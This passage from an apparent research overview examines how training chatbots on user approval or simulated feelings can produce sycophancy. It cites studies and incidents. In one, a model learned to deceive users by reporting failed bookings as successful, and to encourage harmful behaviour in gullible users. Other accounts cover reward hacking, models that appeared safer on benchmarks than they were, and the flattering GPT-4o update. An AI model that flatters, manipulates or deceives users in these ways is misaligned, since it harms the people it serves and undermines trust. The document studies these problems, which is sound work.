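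*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe later methods that pool many trials and estimate two relationships. The patient-level relationship is whether patients with better surrogate scores have better outcomes. The trial-level relationship is whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. They also quote British guidance that warns against relying on the patient-level relationship alone.

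The correlation of 0.28 between alliance and recovery is a patient-level figure. A trial-level figure for chatbots would require many trials that compare different versions of a model and measure both felt support and later benefit, and hardly any such trials exist.

*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows that a measure can correlate perfectly with patients' outcomes and still be wrong about whether a treatment helps or harms them. For example, in a trial of the drug finasteride, men who took it had less prostate cancer overall than men on placebo but more of the dangerous, high-grade kind, which a count of all cancers would not have shown.

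The same paper warns against assuming that a surrogate that is valid for one type of treatment is valid for another. Statins lower both cholesterol and the risk of heart disease. Combined hormone therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but it increased cardiac events in a large trial. Felt support could fail as a surrogate in the same way if therapists produce it mostly by listening well and a trained model produces it by other means.

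### Goodhart's law

Economists and AI researchers usually call this kind of problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people try to use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the idea and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. The familiar version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

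Some measures hold up fairly well as targets, so Goodhart's law ("when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure") is too strong as a universal law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes it more precise by distinguishing four ways a proxy can fail.

Regressional failure happens whenever the proxy is imperfect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but by less than their height suggests. Likewise, some of the highest-rated replies got their ratings because the user was in a good mood.

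Extremal failure happens when strong selection produces cases unlike those in which the predictor was found to work. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than their designers planned for. Similarly, reassurance might help a frightened person up to a point, then crowd out other kinds of help.

In causal failure, someone changes the proxy without affecting the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by altering them. A model could raise perceived empathy by telling users it cares about them, without understanding them any better.

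Adversarial failure occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it. A product team whose bonuses depended on satisfaction scores might find similar ways to raise them.

The size of the problem also depends on how often the measure is badly wrong. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, choosing high scorers still improves the goal, though less than the scores suggest. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. Replies that users adore for bad reasons would have errors of this kind.

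### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real model. Suppose that felt support, F, has two sources. One is *a*, the support a user feels from being understood and worked with, and the other is *b*, the support she feels from being agreed with. Suppose also that understanding helps her later and agreement harms her equally, so that benefit, B, is the difference:

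F = a + b
B = a − b

All four quantities are measured relative to the average reply, so a negative value means below average. Let *a* and *b* be independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.64 and 0.36. F and B then each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which matches the figure for alliance. A researcher who studied these replies would correctly report that felt support predicts benefit.

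Suppose a developer has the model write 16 replies to each message and sends the one with the highest F. On average, the best of 16 is about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Understanding accounts for 64% of the variance in F and therefore 64% of this gain, and agreement accounts for the rest. Benefit rises by about 0.49, so the user is better off, though by much less than her rating suggests.

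Training goes beyond choosing among replies that the model already writes, because it changes the model so that it writes different ones. Suppose that the cost of shifting the average reply by *a* and *b* is

a²/(2k_a) + b²/(2k_b)

where a larger *k* means that the quality is easier to increase. If training maximizes F minus *w* times this cost, the best shifts are *a* = k_a/*w* and *b* = k_b/*w*. Felt support therefore rises by (k_a + k_b)/*w*, and benefit changes by (k_a − k_b)/*w*. If agreement is three times as easy to produce as understanding, benefit falls by half as much as felt support rises.

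| How F rises by 1.77 | Change in *a* | Change in *b* | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of 16 replies | +1.13 | +0.64 | +0.49 |
| Training, agreement three times as easy | +0.44 | +1.32 | −0.88 |
| Training, understanding three times as easy | +1.32 | +0.44 | +0.88 |

The variances of 0.64 and 0.36 determine the correlation but don't appear in the formulas for training. The correlation describes how existing replies vary, while training changes whatever is easiest to change.

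Checking the correlation again after training would not reveal the problem. If training shifts the averages without changing the spread, F and B still correlate at 0.28 among the new replies, even though the average user is worse off. Prentice's criterion would reveal it, because among users who felt equally supported, those who talked to the agreeable trained model would be about 1.4 standard deviations worse off, on average, than those who talked to the original.

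### When the result reverses

The outcome depends mainly on whether agreement is easier to produce than understanding, and there are reasons to think it is. A model can agree with the woman using only what she typed, but to understand the quarrel it would need to get facts about her sister through follow-up questions. Anderson and colleagues also argue that models trained on approval learn to confuse empathy with endorsement.

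However, users may recognize easy agreement and not rate it higher. Chi and colleagues' raters, for example, showed no clear preference for replies with more endorsement. If understanding is an easier way to earn a high rating than agreement, training on felt support raises benefit. Once understanding is about 1.8 times as easy, training raises benefit more than picking the best of 16 replies does for the same rise in felt support.

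The example also assumes that agreement does as much harm as understanding does good. If each unit of agreement does only *c* units of harm, benefit changes in proportion to k_a − *c*·k_b. When agreement is three times as easy as understanding, benefit falls only if *c* is more than a third. If the sister has been cruel for years, agreement may help, which would make *c* negative. The example further simplifies by treating *a* and *b* as independent. One sentence can both comfort and agree, and it is an open question how far training can separate the two.

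The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model offers some protection, because it is large for changes toward replies that the starting model rarely wrote. If the qualities are normally distributed among the starting model's replies, the penalty has exactly the form given above, with each *k* equal to the variance of that quality. With variances of 0.64 and 0.36, training would raise benefit in the same proportion as picking the best of 16 replies.

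This protection works only if the model's replies to the same message vary more in understanding than in agreement. The figure of 0.28 doesn't show whether they do, because it comes mostly from comparing different patients with different therapists. If the replies to the woman differ mainly in how far they take her side, felt support and benefit are negatively related among those replies from the start, and even picking the reply with the highest felt support out of 16 would harm her.

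Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this point. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the common name for preference training with a reward model.) For gentle training with the usual penalty,

change in a behaviour ≈ strength of training × covariance of the behaviour with reward

where the covariance is taken across the starting model's replies to the same message. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the replies that show it already tend to score higher. With stronger training the direction can flip, because a few replies with extremely high scores can come to dominate.

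One experiment used factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of N replies produced more agreement as N grew, while on the others it produced less. These percentages may not carry over to family quarrels, where neither a rater nor a reward model can check who is right.

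### Overoptimization of reward models

So far the example has assumed that training optimizes felt support directly. In practice, the score often comes from a reward model, which adds its own errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of these errors in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies in place of people. Smaller reward models were trained on most of these labels. The researchers then optimized replies against a smaller model and tracked the scores the large model gave them.

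The large model's score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, even as the smaller model's score went on rising. For picking the best of *n* replies, the large model's score R followed

R = d(g − h·d)

*d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new replies have moved from the starting model's. The constant *g* reflects the early gains, and *h* reflects the growing damage. The score peaks at *d* = g/(2h) and returns to its starting value at *d* = g/h. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with *n* up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, gave a similar rise and fall, with log *d* in place of the last *d*.

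Random errors that follow a bell curve would have reduced the gains but never caused a fall. Gao and colleagues blame the fall mostly on extremal failure, in which the small reward models scored replies unlike any in their training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model might keep giving longer answers higher scores even after they had become far too long.

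Benefit in the worked example could rise and then fall for a different reason. A model may easily learn to understand people somewhat better, but one typed message contains only so much to understand. Once the model reaches that limit, it can increase felt support further only by agreeing with users more. In that case, light training would help users, but heavier training would undo the gains.

A stronger penalty on moving away from the starting model did not solve the problem in these experiments. It worked much like stopping training early and did not improve the large model's score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Similarly, increasing *w* in the worked example makes both shifts smaller, but a harmful change is still harmful.

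More ratings help, but with sharply diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters. With M comparisons, the best score the researchers could reach grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only about 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. This pattern held fairly well even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

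They also proved a limit on the possible gain:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true scores among replies, K is the KL divergence that training allows, and *p* is the share of possible replies that suit a given message. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit and risks the kind of fall that Gao and colleagues saw. Developers should therefore let a model move further only as they collect more comparisons, and even then only slowly. Removing the reward model doesn't avoid this problem, since Aouad and colleagues cite work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons.

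Both experiments treat the labels as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out a further source of error, which is any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this mismatch as training on human approval instead of human benefit. Even if unlimited ratings let a reward model predict felt support perfectly, training on it would still increase agreement wherever agreement was the easier way to raise the score. Developers can discover a reward model's errors by asking people to rate the new replies. But if people give high ratings to replies that don't benefit them, the new ratings will be high too, and developers will learn of the problem only by finding out how users are doing weeks later.

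## What models learn from approval and simulated feelings

Whether training on felt support helps or harms people depends largely on whether a model can earn a high score more easily by agreeing with them or by understanding them. Experiments with simulated users give part of the answer, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each published material on approval from real users.

### Training on a simulated person's feelings

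In July 2025, a team at the Chinese company Tencent came close to training a model directly on felt support. In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a person with a problem and used that person's simulated feelings as the reward for training a second model.

Each simulated user has a personality, a detailed history of the problem and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen or wanting practical advice. After every reply, the model playing the user writes out what the reply was trying to do, whether it fits the hidden wish and how the character would feel about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by as much as 10 points. The conversation lasts at most ten turns, and the user leaves early if the score reaches either end. If the final score is e_T, the reward for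 the whole conversation is

r = e_T / 100

"Verifiable" here means that anyone can read the reasoning behind each change in the score, not that anyone checked the score against a real person's feelings during training. The instructions encouraged the same behavior as the reward, since they described the user as a friend and told the model to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer.

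The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 500 such scenarios and tested it on 100 others. A conversation counted as a success if the user's score reached 100 and as a failure if the score ended below 10.

| Model | Average final score | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 51% | 4% |
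| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 55% | 4% |

The trained model lost about a point on a mathematics test, and its coding score rose slightly. So a small model can learn to produce this kind of felt support with little loss of other abilities.

However, the model learned to please simulated users, played by DeepSeek-V3 in both training and testing. In other tests, AI judges graded its replies for qualities such as insight and empathy. Wang and colleagues report no human outcomes, but they cite earlier evidence that the emotion score correlates strongly with the Barrett–Lennard Relationship Inventory, a questionnaire about how understood and accepted a person feels. That would make the score a reasonable proxy for felt support, but simulated users have no lives after the conversation in which to measure later effects, such as better sleep or a repaired relationship.

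Praise became more common in the replies, and what Wang and colleagues call deep empathy became about eight times as common in the best run, while advice and analysis stayed rare. They see this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. But their category of deep empathy includes replies in which the model agrees with the user by saying it feels the same way, so the figures count endorsement together with understanding. They also looked for reward hacking, which is when a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't intend, but they checked only for replies padded to make them longer and found no sign of it.

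Another of their experiments suggests that a developer who chooses a simulated user by the resulting scores will tend to choose one that is easy to please. The researchers built a more demanding user, who revealed less and reacted well to 33% of supportive replies instead of 52%. After training with this user, the model scored only 66.4 on the original test. A version that didn't write out its thinking before replying scored just 19.8, compared with 61.7 after training with the easier user. They explain, sensibly, that a weak model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But they also say the easier user may respond well to general encouragement even when it misses what she wanted.

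Later projects have mostly refined the same signal. *EIBench* (2026) rewards each turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, instead of waiting until the conversation ends. In *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) focused training on the kinds of conversation their model got right about half the time. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 53.9 to 79.2 on the benchmark Tencent had used. They kept the simulated users fixed, partly because users that adapt along with the model could become too accepting. *Echo-N1* (2025) adds a reward for making a conversation feel like chatting with a real person.

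*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves further away from a single score for feelings. It notes that someone may need reassurance first, then understanding, then practical guidance, and argues that the criteria for grading replies should change in the same order.

### Simulated users who want to hear that they did nothing wrong

More than a year later, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) published the most careful search for reward hacking in this kind of training, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They put the share of validation-seekers among Tencent's 500 simulated users at 24.6%. That matches the combined share of the 66 users who believe they did nothing wrong and want the other person to agree, and the 57 who want sincere praise for what they did. The researchers retrained the same 7-billion-parameter model several times and changed only this share,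 from none to half.

They then gave each version 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as endorsement if it said the poster was not in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs, so a warm reply that also pointed out a fault usually didn't count. AI judges labelled the replies. When two human annotators gave a reply the same label, the AI judges agreed with them about 97% of the time.

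Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without any validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the share of validation-seekers raised the figure by three or four points. In this experiment, then, training on simulated feelings made the model more agreeable only when some of the simulated people wanted validation.

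The model also endorsed more of the posters who were not at fault. Zhang and colleagues used signal-detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, to find out whether it had become worse at telling the two groups apart or just readier to say yes. Let H be the share of blameless posters it endorses and F the share of at-fault posters. If z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, then

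d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

A high d′ means that the model distinguishes well between blameless posters and those at fault, and a high c means that it is reluctant to endorse anyone. Before training, it endorsed 61% of the blameless posters (H) and 34% of those at fault (F), so d′ was about 0.69 and c about 0.07. The researchers estimate that raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowers c by 0.46 and raises d′ by 0.12. By those figures, the model would distinguish the two groups at least as well as before, but it would endorse about 79% of the blameless posters and 50% of those at fault.

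Asking for honesty barely helped. Training with validation-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault posters by 11 points when the post ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was wrong, and by 13 points when it had no such request. The model learned to be equally agreeable with everyone, probably because opening messages gave poor clues to what each simulated user wanted, and because it challenged users so rarely during training that it had few chances to be rewarded for it.

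The researchers also replaced the emotion score with an AI grader's overall rating of the conversation. The grader didn't have access to the hidden wish, and its instructions didn't mention agreement, yet the increase among at-fault posters who asked for honesty only fell from 17 points to 13. The grader could still read the user's pleased or displeased reactions, which probably revealed the preference for agreement.

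This fits the formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which a behaviour spreads if replies that show it tend to earn more reward. The link between endorsement and reward comes from users who seek validation, and it nearly disappears without them. This is encouraging in one way for felt support as a target, because a developer could choose the simulated users. But many real users who describe a quarrel would like to hear that they were right.

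Standard tests didn't detect the change. The trained Qwen models stayed within about four points of the original on a common sycophancy benchmark, and a benchmark of emotional intelligence showed no pattern. Zhang and colleagues also tested empathy-trained models that other teams had already released. When at-fault posters had asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than the models they were built from did. The increase was only three to six points for one of Tencent's own models, while Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled runs, since the released models differ from their originals in many ways, and one of the two models the researchers had predicted would show the effect did not clearly do so.

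The controlled runs also have limits. They mostly used one small model, and when the researchers tried a second, it became somewhat more agreeable even in a run without validation-seekers. The verdicts came from strangers who had read only one side of the story, just as a model has only the woman's account of why she left the birthday lunch.

### Users who are easily swayed

In an older experiment with a more alarming result, the trained model singled out some people for harm. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that companies collect. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, they trained the model to write more like it did in the best-rated conversations and less like it did in the worst-rated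 ones, then collected new ratings.

The conversations covered personal problems, risky choices, political opinions and travel bookings that failed because of a hidden software error. The simulated users rated replies by how pleased they were at the time. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users' self-destructive wishes, playing down the dangers of risky choices and reporting that failed bookings had gone through.

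Williams and colleagues acknowledge that few real people would reward a therapist for encouraging a harmful habit, so they reran the conversations about personal problems with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. Background information hinted that these users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the other 98% were independent. The model learned to encourage harm among the 2% and to treat everyone else properly. A random sample of 50 users would have more than a one-in-three chance of including none of the people it harmed.

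Zhang and colleagues later found that whether a model can identify which users want agreement partly determines which of the two outcomes occurs. When they stated each user's goal in words during training, their model endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault users less than it had before training. A model that can't identify who wants agreement gives more of it to everyone. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations have more clues about what each user wants.

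Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. That helped in some settings but backfired with the failed bookings, where the trained model stopped lying about them and started talking people out of travelling, which is harder to recognize as a fault. Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language mostly failed to distinguish the harmful models from the original.

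The experiment shows what training can do if a small group of users rewards harmful replies. It doesn't measure how large that group is in real life, because the researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. They ruled out a trial with real users as costly and ethically doubtful. The models are small and old by now, though versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters behaved in much the same way. One argument for relying on paid raters instead of users is that raters are harder to exploit, as Williams and colleagues point out, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply.

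### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

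OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether a reply is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules, and liked by users. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the changes in this update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

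It is easy to see how this could happen when signals are added together. Suppose that an agreeing reply scores 0.3 higher than a candid one on user ratings and 0.2 lower on everything else. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the agreeing reply's overall advantage is

0.3·w − 0.2·(1 − w)

which is negative when *w* is below 0.4 and positive above it. Training would discourage agreement on one side of that line and encourage it on the other, although nobody's opinion of any reply had changed. These numbers are invented, but they show why a signal can seem harmless in small amounts.

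The case is weaker evidence against user ratings than people sometimes claim. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and the company suspects that changes that looked beneficial individually caused the problem when combined. OpenAI didn't report results for a version trained without the ratings, which a proper test would need.

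How the company's checks failed is clearer. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' approval, a decision it later called wrong. User approval had therefore shaped the model in training and then helped decide whether it was fit to release, and a check based on approval can't detect when people approve of something that is bad for them.

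By Sunday 27 April, early use and user feedback had convinced the company to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning everyone to an earlier version. So feedback also helped expose the problem, at least when the flattery was this blatant. A model only slightly more agreeable than the earlier version might have stayed in use much longer.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the ratings are good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help somewhat, because people's enthusiasm for a model can fade over a month of use, but people can also stay satisfied for years with a habit that does them no good.

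### The protests over GPT-4o's withdrawal

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and one student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying customers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work. Many objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from 381 accounts, and people who post under a protest hashtag are not typical users. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers more than 50,000 posts that fitted one of its themes. There, 30% concerned people's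 experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in the company, and about 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update more than three months before the protests, so users were asking for a different version of the model, and their protests don't prove that they had become attached to a sycophant. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold. It also mentions a researcher who regarded such attachment as a safety concern in itself. But people would also protest if they lost a good therapist. The users' distress is strong evidence of felt support, but we can infer very little from it about whether the model helped or harmed them.

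The protests affected later models. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, it said that feedback from users who preferred the model's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Approval can therefore influence a model even if no rating enters its training, because companies listen to customers when they decide what the next model should be like.

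### Half a million rated Claude conversations

Anthropic's user ratings show more precisely which conversations people approve of. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations with Claude that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions.

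All three could happen to the woman from the birthday lunch. A model might agree that her sister is a narcissist, which could distort her beliefs. It might tell her she was right to leave, and she might adopt its moral judgement in place of her own. Or it might write the message that breaks off contact, and she might send it unchanged. The researchers use the word "potential" because they can seldom tell from a transcript whether any of this did harm.

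Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded each conversation from "none" to "severe." More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind. Beliefs were most often at risk because Claude validated what the user already thought, and the belief was most often about what was going on in someone else's mind.

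Rated conversations with at least a moderate risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk concerned beliefs, values or actions. The pattern was similar across subjects, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships more generously than conversations about code doesn't fully explain it.

Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who had come to believe something false still gave more thumbs-up than average, and in the ordinary conversations most of these users kept believing it. Ratings were far below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, regretted it immediately and said it hadn't sounded like them.

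The low ratings in that last group are less informative than they look, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, so unhappy users were bound to be overrepresented. They would not have counted someone who sent the message and was glad of it, or someone who regretted it a week later but never reopened the conversation. The second person's earlier thumbs-up would still stand. The finding about beliefs is more troubling for anyone who trains models on approval, because people who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain.

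The ratings also come from people who chose to give them, and each covers a whole conversation. Sharma and colleagues point out that they can't tell from these ratings how the same person would have rated a different reply. People who come for validation may just rate more generously.

### What a standard reward model favours

If users approve of such conversations, a reward model would probably favour the replies in them, and training would probably make those replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a reward model about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which the user invites a disempowering reply, for example by asking the model to confirm a suspicion or make a decision for her, and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answered each one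 32 times, and another model judged which answers were disempowering.

The researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, up to all 32. The share of picked answers that were disempowering changed little as the sets grew. For comparison, they simulated one reward model that always chose a disempowering answer where it could and another that always avoided them.

This contradicts the simple account in which users like agreement, reward models learn that preference, and training amplifies it. One possible reason is that Anthropic's reward model was meant to favour honesty as well as reflect thumbs-up ratings, which may have cancelled out a preference for validation. This would fit OpenAI's account that its main reward signal had held sycophancy in check.

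Another possible reason is that the thumbs-up ratings compare different people in different conversations, whereas the reward model compared answers to the same message. Training depends on the second kind of comparison. People who seek validation could be unusually satisfied users without preferring the disempowering answer to a better one.

The test may also have missed a real preference. The researchers found that their judge sometimes classified nearly identical answers differently, which would make any effect harder to detect. Picking the best of 32 answers is weaker optimization than full training, and Gao and colleagues had to optimize much further before some of their reward models failed badly. The 360 conversations were artificial and deliberately difficult, so they are weak evidence about everyday use.

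Even at face value, the result is only partly reassuring. Often one of the available answers left the decision to the user, but the reward model did not consistently score it higher than the others. Suppose the woman asks for a message to end things with her sister. One reply contains the message, and another first asks what she hopes will happen afterwards. If a reward model gives both the same score, training on those scores will not make a model worse, but it will not correct a model that already tends to write the message.

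## Whether comfort can be separated from agreement

In the earlier worked example, training on felt support harmed users because the easiest way to raise felt support was to agree with them. If a model can make people feel supported by comforting them without taking their side, developers could raise felt support at much less risk. But if comforting people always involves agreeing with them, each gain in felt support makes the model a little less honest.

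### Feelings and claims

In principle, comfort is easy to separate from agreement. Validating a feeling means treating it as an understandable reaction, without endorsing the account of events that comes with it. The woman who left the birthday lunch is the authority on whether she felt humiliated, but she could be wrong about whether her sister meant to humiliate her.

Chi and colleagues worked with a clinical psychologist to turn this into a nine-item scoring guide. One item covers validating the user's feelings, regardless of the facts. Three others cover forms of endorsement, which are stating another person's motives as fact ("They clearly don't respect you"), agreeing with the user about blame ("That was unfair and disrespectful"), and expressing more emotion about the events than the user did.

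Ordinary speech does not clearly separate comfort from agreement. Saying "Anyone would be hurt by that" validates a feeling but also accepts the user's account of what happened. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) points out that the same form of reply can be harmless in one conversation and misleading in another, which makes wording alone a poor test for sycophancy.

### Soothing and endorsing in 8,930 replies

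Chi and colleagues had two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, score GPT-5.6's replies to the Reddit posts on all nine items. Both models scored 8,930 of the replies. A factor analysis, which looks for items that rise and fall together, sorted the nine into three groups. The first, soothing, consists of validating the user's feelings, calming them and affirming their worth. The second, reframing, consists of offering other explanations, teaching some general psychology and disputing the user's view of who was to blame. The third consists of the three endorsement items.

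Endorsement had almost no correlation with soothing (0.04) and a slightly negative one with reframing (−0.10), so a very comforting reply was about as likely as any other to take the user's side. Soothing was also much more common than endorsement. Each soothing item appeared in at least 80% of replies, while the endorsement items appeared in 19% to 40%.

The personas show that a developer can change comfort and agreement separately. The table gives the average change from GPT-5.6's plain reply to the same post, in standard deviations.

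| Instruction | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply as a close friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Reply as a licensed therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

The two-sentence therapist instruction made the model more comforting and slightly less inclined to agree. The friend persona's extra endorsement was mostly calm agreement about motives and blame. Friend replies stated an unproven motive or outcome as fact 13 percentage points more often than therapist replies, but they were no more likely to heighten the emotion.

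According to the formula of Shapira and colleagues, gentle training that rewards soothing should barely change endorsement if the two are uncorrelated. But the formula applies to replies to the same message, and the correlation of 0.04 pools replies to thousands of different posts. That correlation also averages over small differences between the soothing items. Validating feelings was correlated slightly positively with endorsement, and calming the person slightly negatively, so a reward for validation alone might increase agreement a little.

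Replies to people who were venting contained more soothing (by 0.58 standard deviations) and more endorsement (by 0.31) than replies to people asking for advice. Replies in the friend persona also contained more endorsement than replies in the therapist persona, and this gap was wider when people were venting.

### What raters miss

Chi and colleagues then checked whether people notice endorsement. Two raters from a professional counselling programme scored 60 of the replies, and members of the public scored the same replies using a simplified version of the guide. The two trained raters agreed that an endorsement item was present in 30 cases. A majority of the lay raters caught 18 of those, or 60%, compared with 86% for soothing. They seldom reported endorsement that wasn't there. The lay raters had been told to look for endorsement, but an ordinary user tapping thumbs-up has no such instructions.

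With only 30 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their agreement with each other was 0.40 on endorsement and 0.80 on soothing, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of what the public missed may be a matter of opinion.

The lay raters found the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful, as the opening section described. So a model can comfort people without agreeing with them, but training on these ratings would reward both kinds of reply almost equally.

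Even a small difference matters here because strong training amplifies slight preferences. The 90% confidence interval for the friend replies' small lead in helpfulness runs from −0.08 to 0.27 points. Chi and colleagues' half-point margin is reasonable for comparing two finished products but too loose for choosing a training signal.

### Training models to be warm

A single instruction separated comfort from agreement, but the best-known training experiment did not separate them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real user conversations in a warmer style, telling it to keep every fact the same. They then fine-tuned five models, training each one further to write like the rewritten replies. The models ranged from a small version of Llama to GPT-4o itself.

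The researchers tested each model before and after warmth training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the increase, 10 to 30 points.) When the user mentioned feeling sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points.

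The researchers also added a false belief to each question, for example by asking for the capital of France and saying it is probably London. On these questions, the warm models' error rates were 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and then agrees that it is flat.

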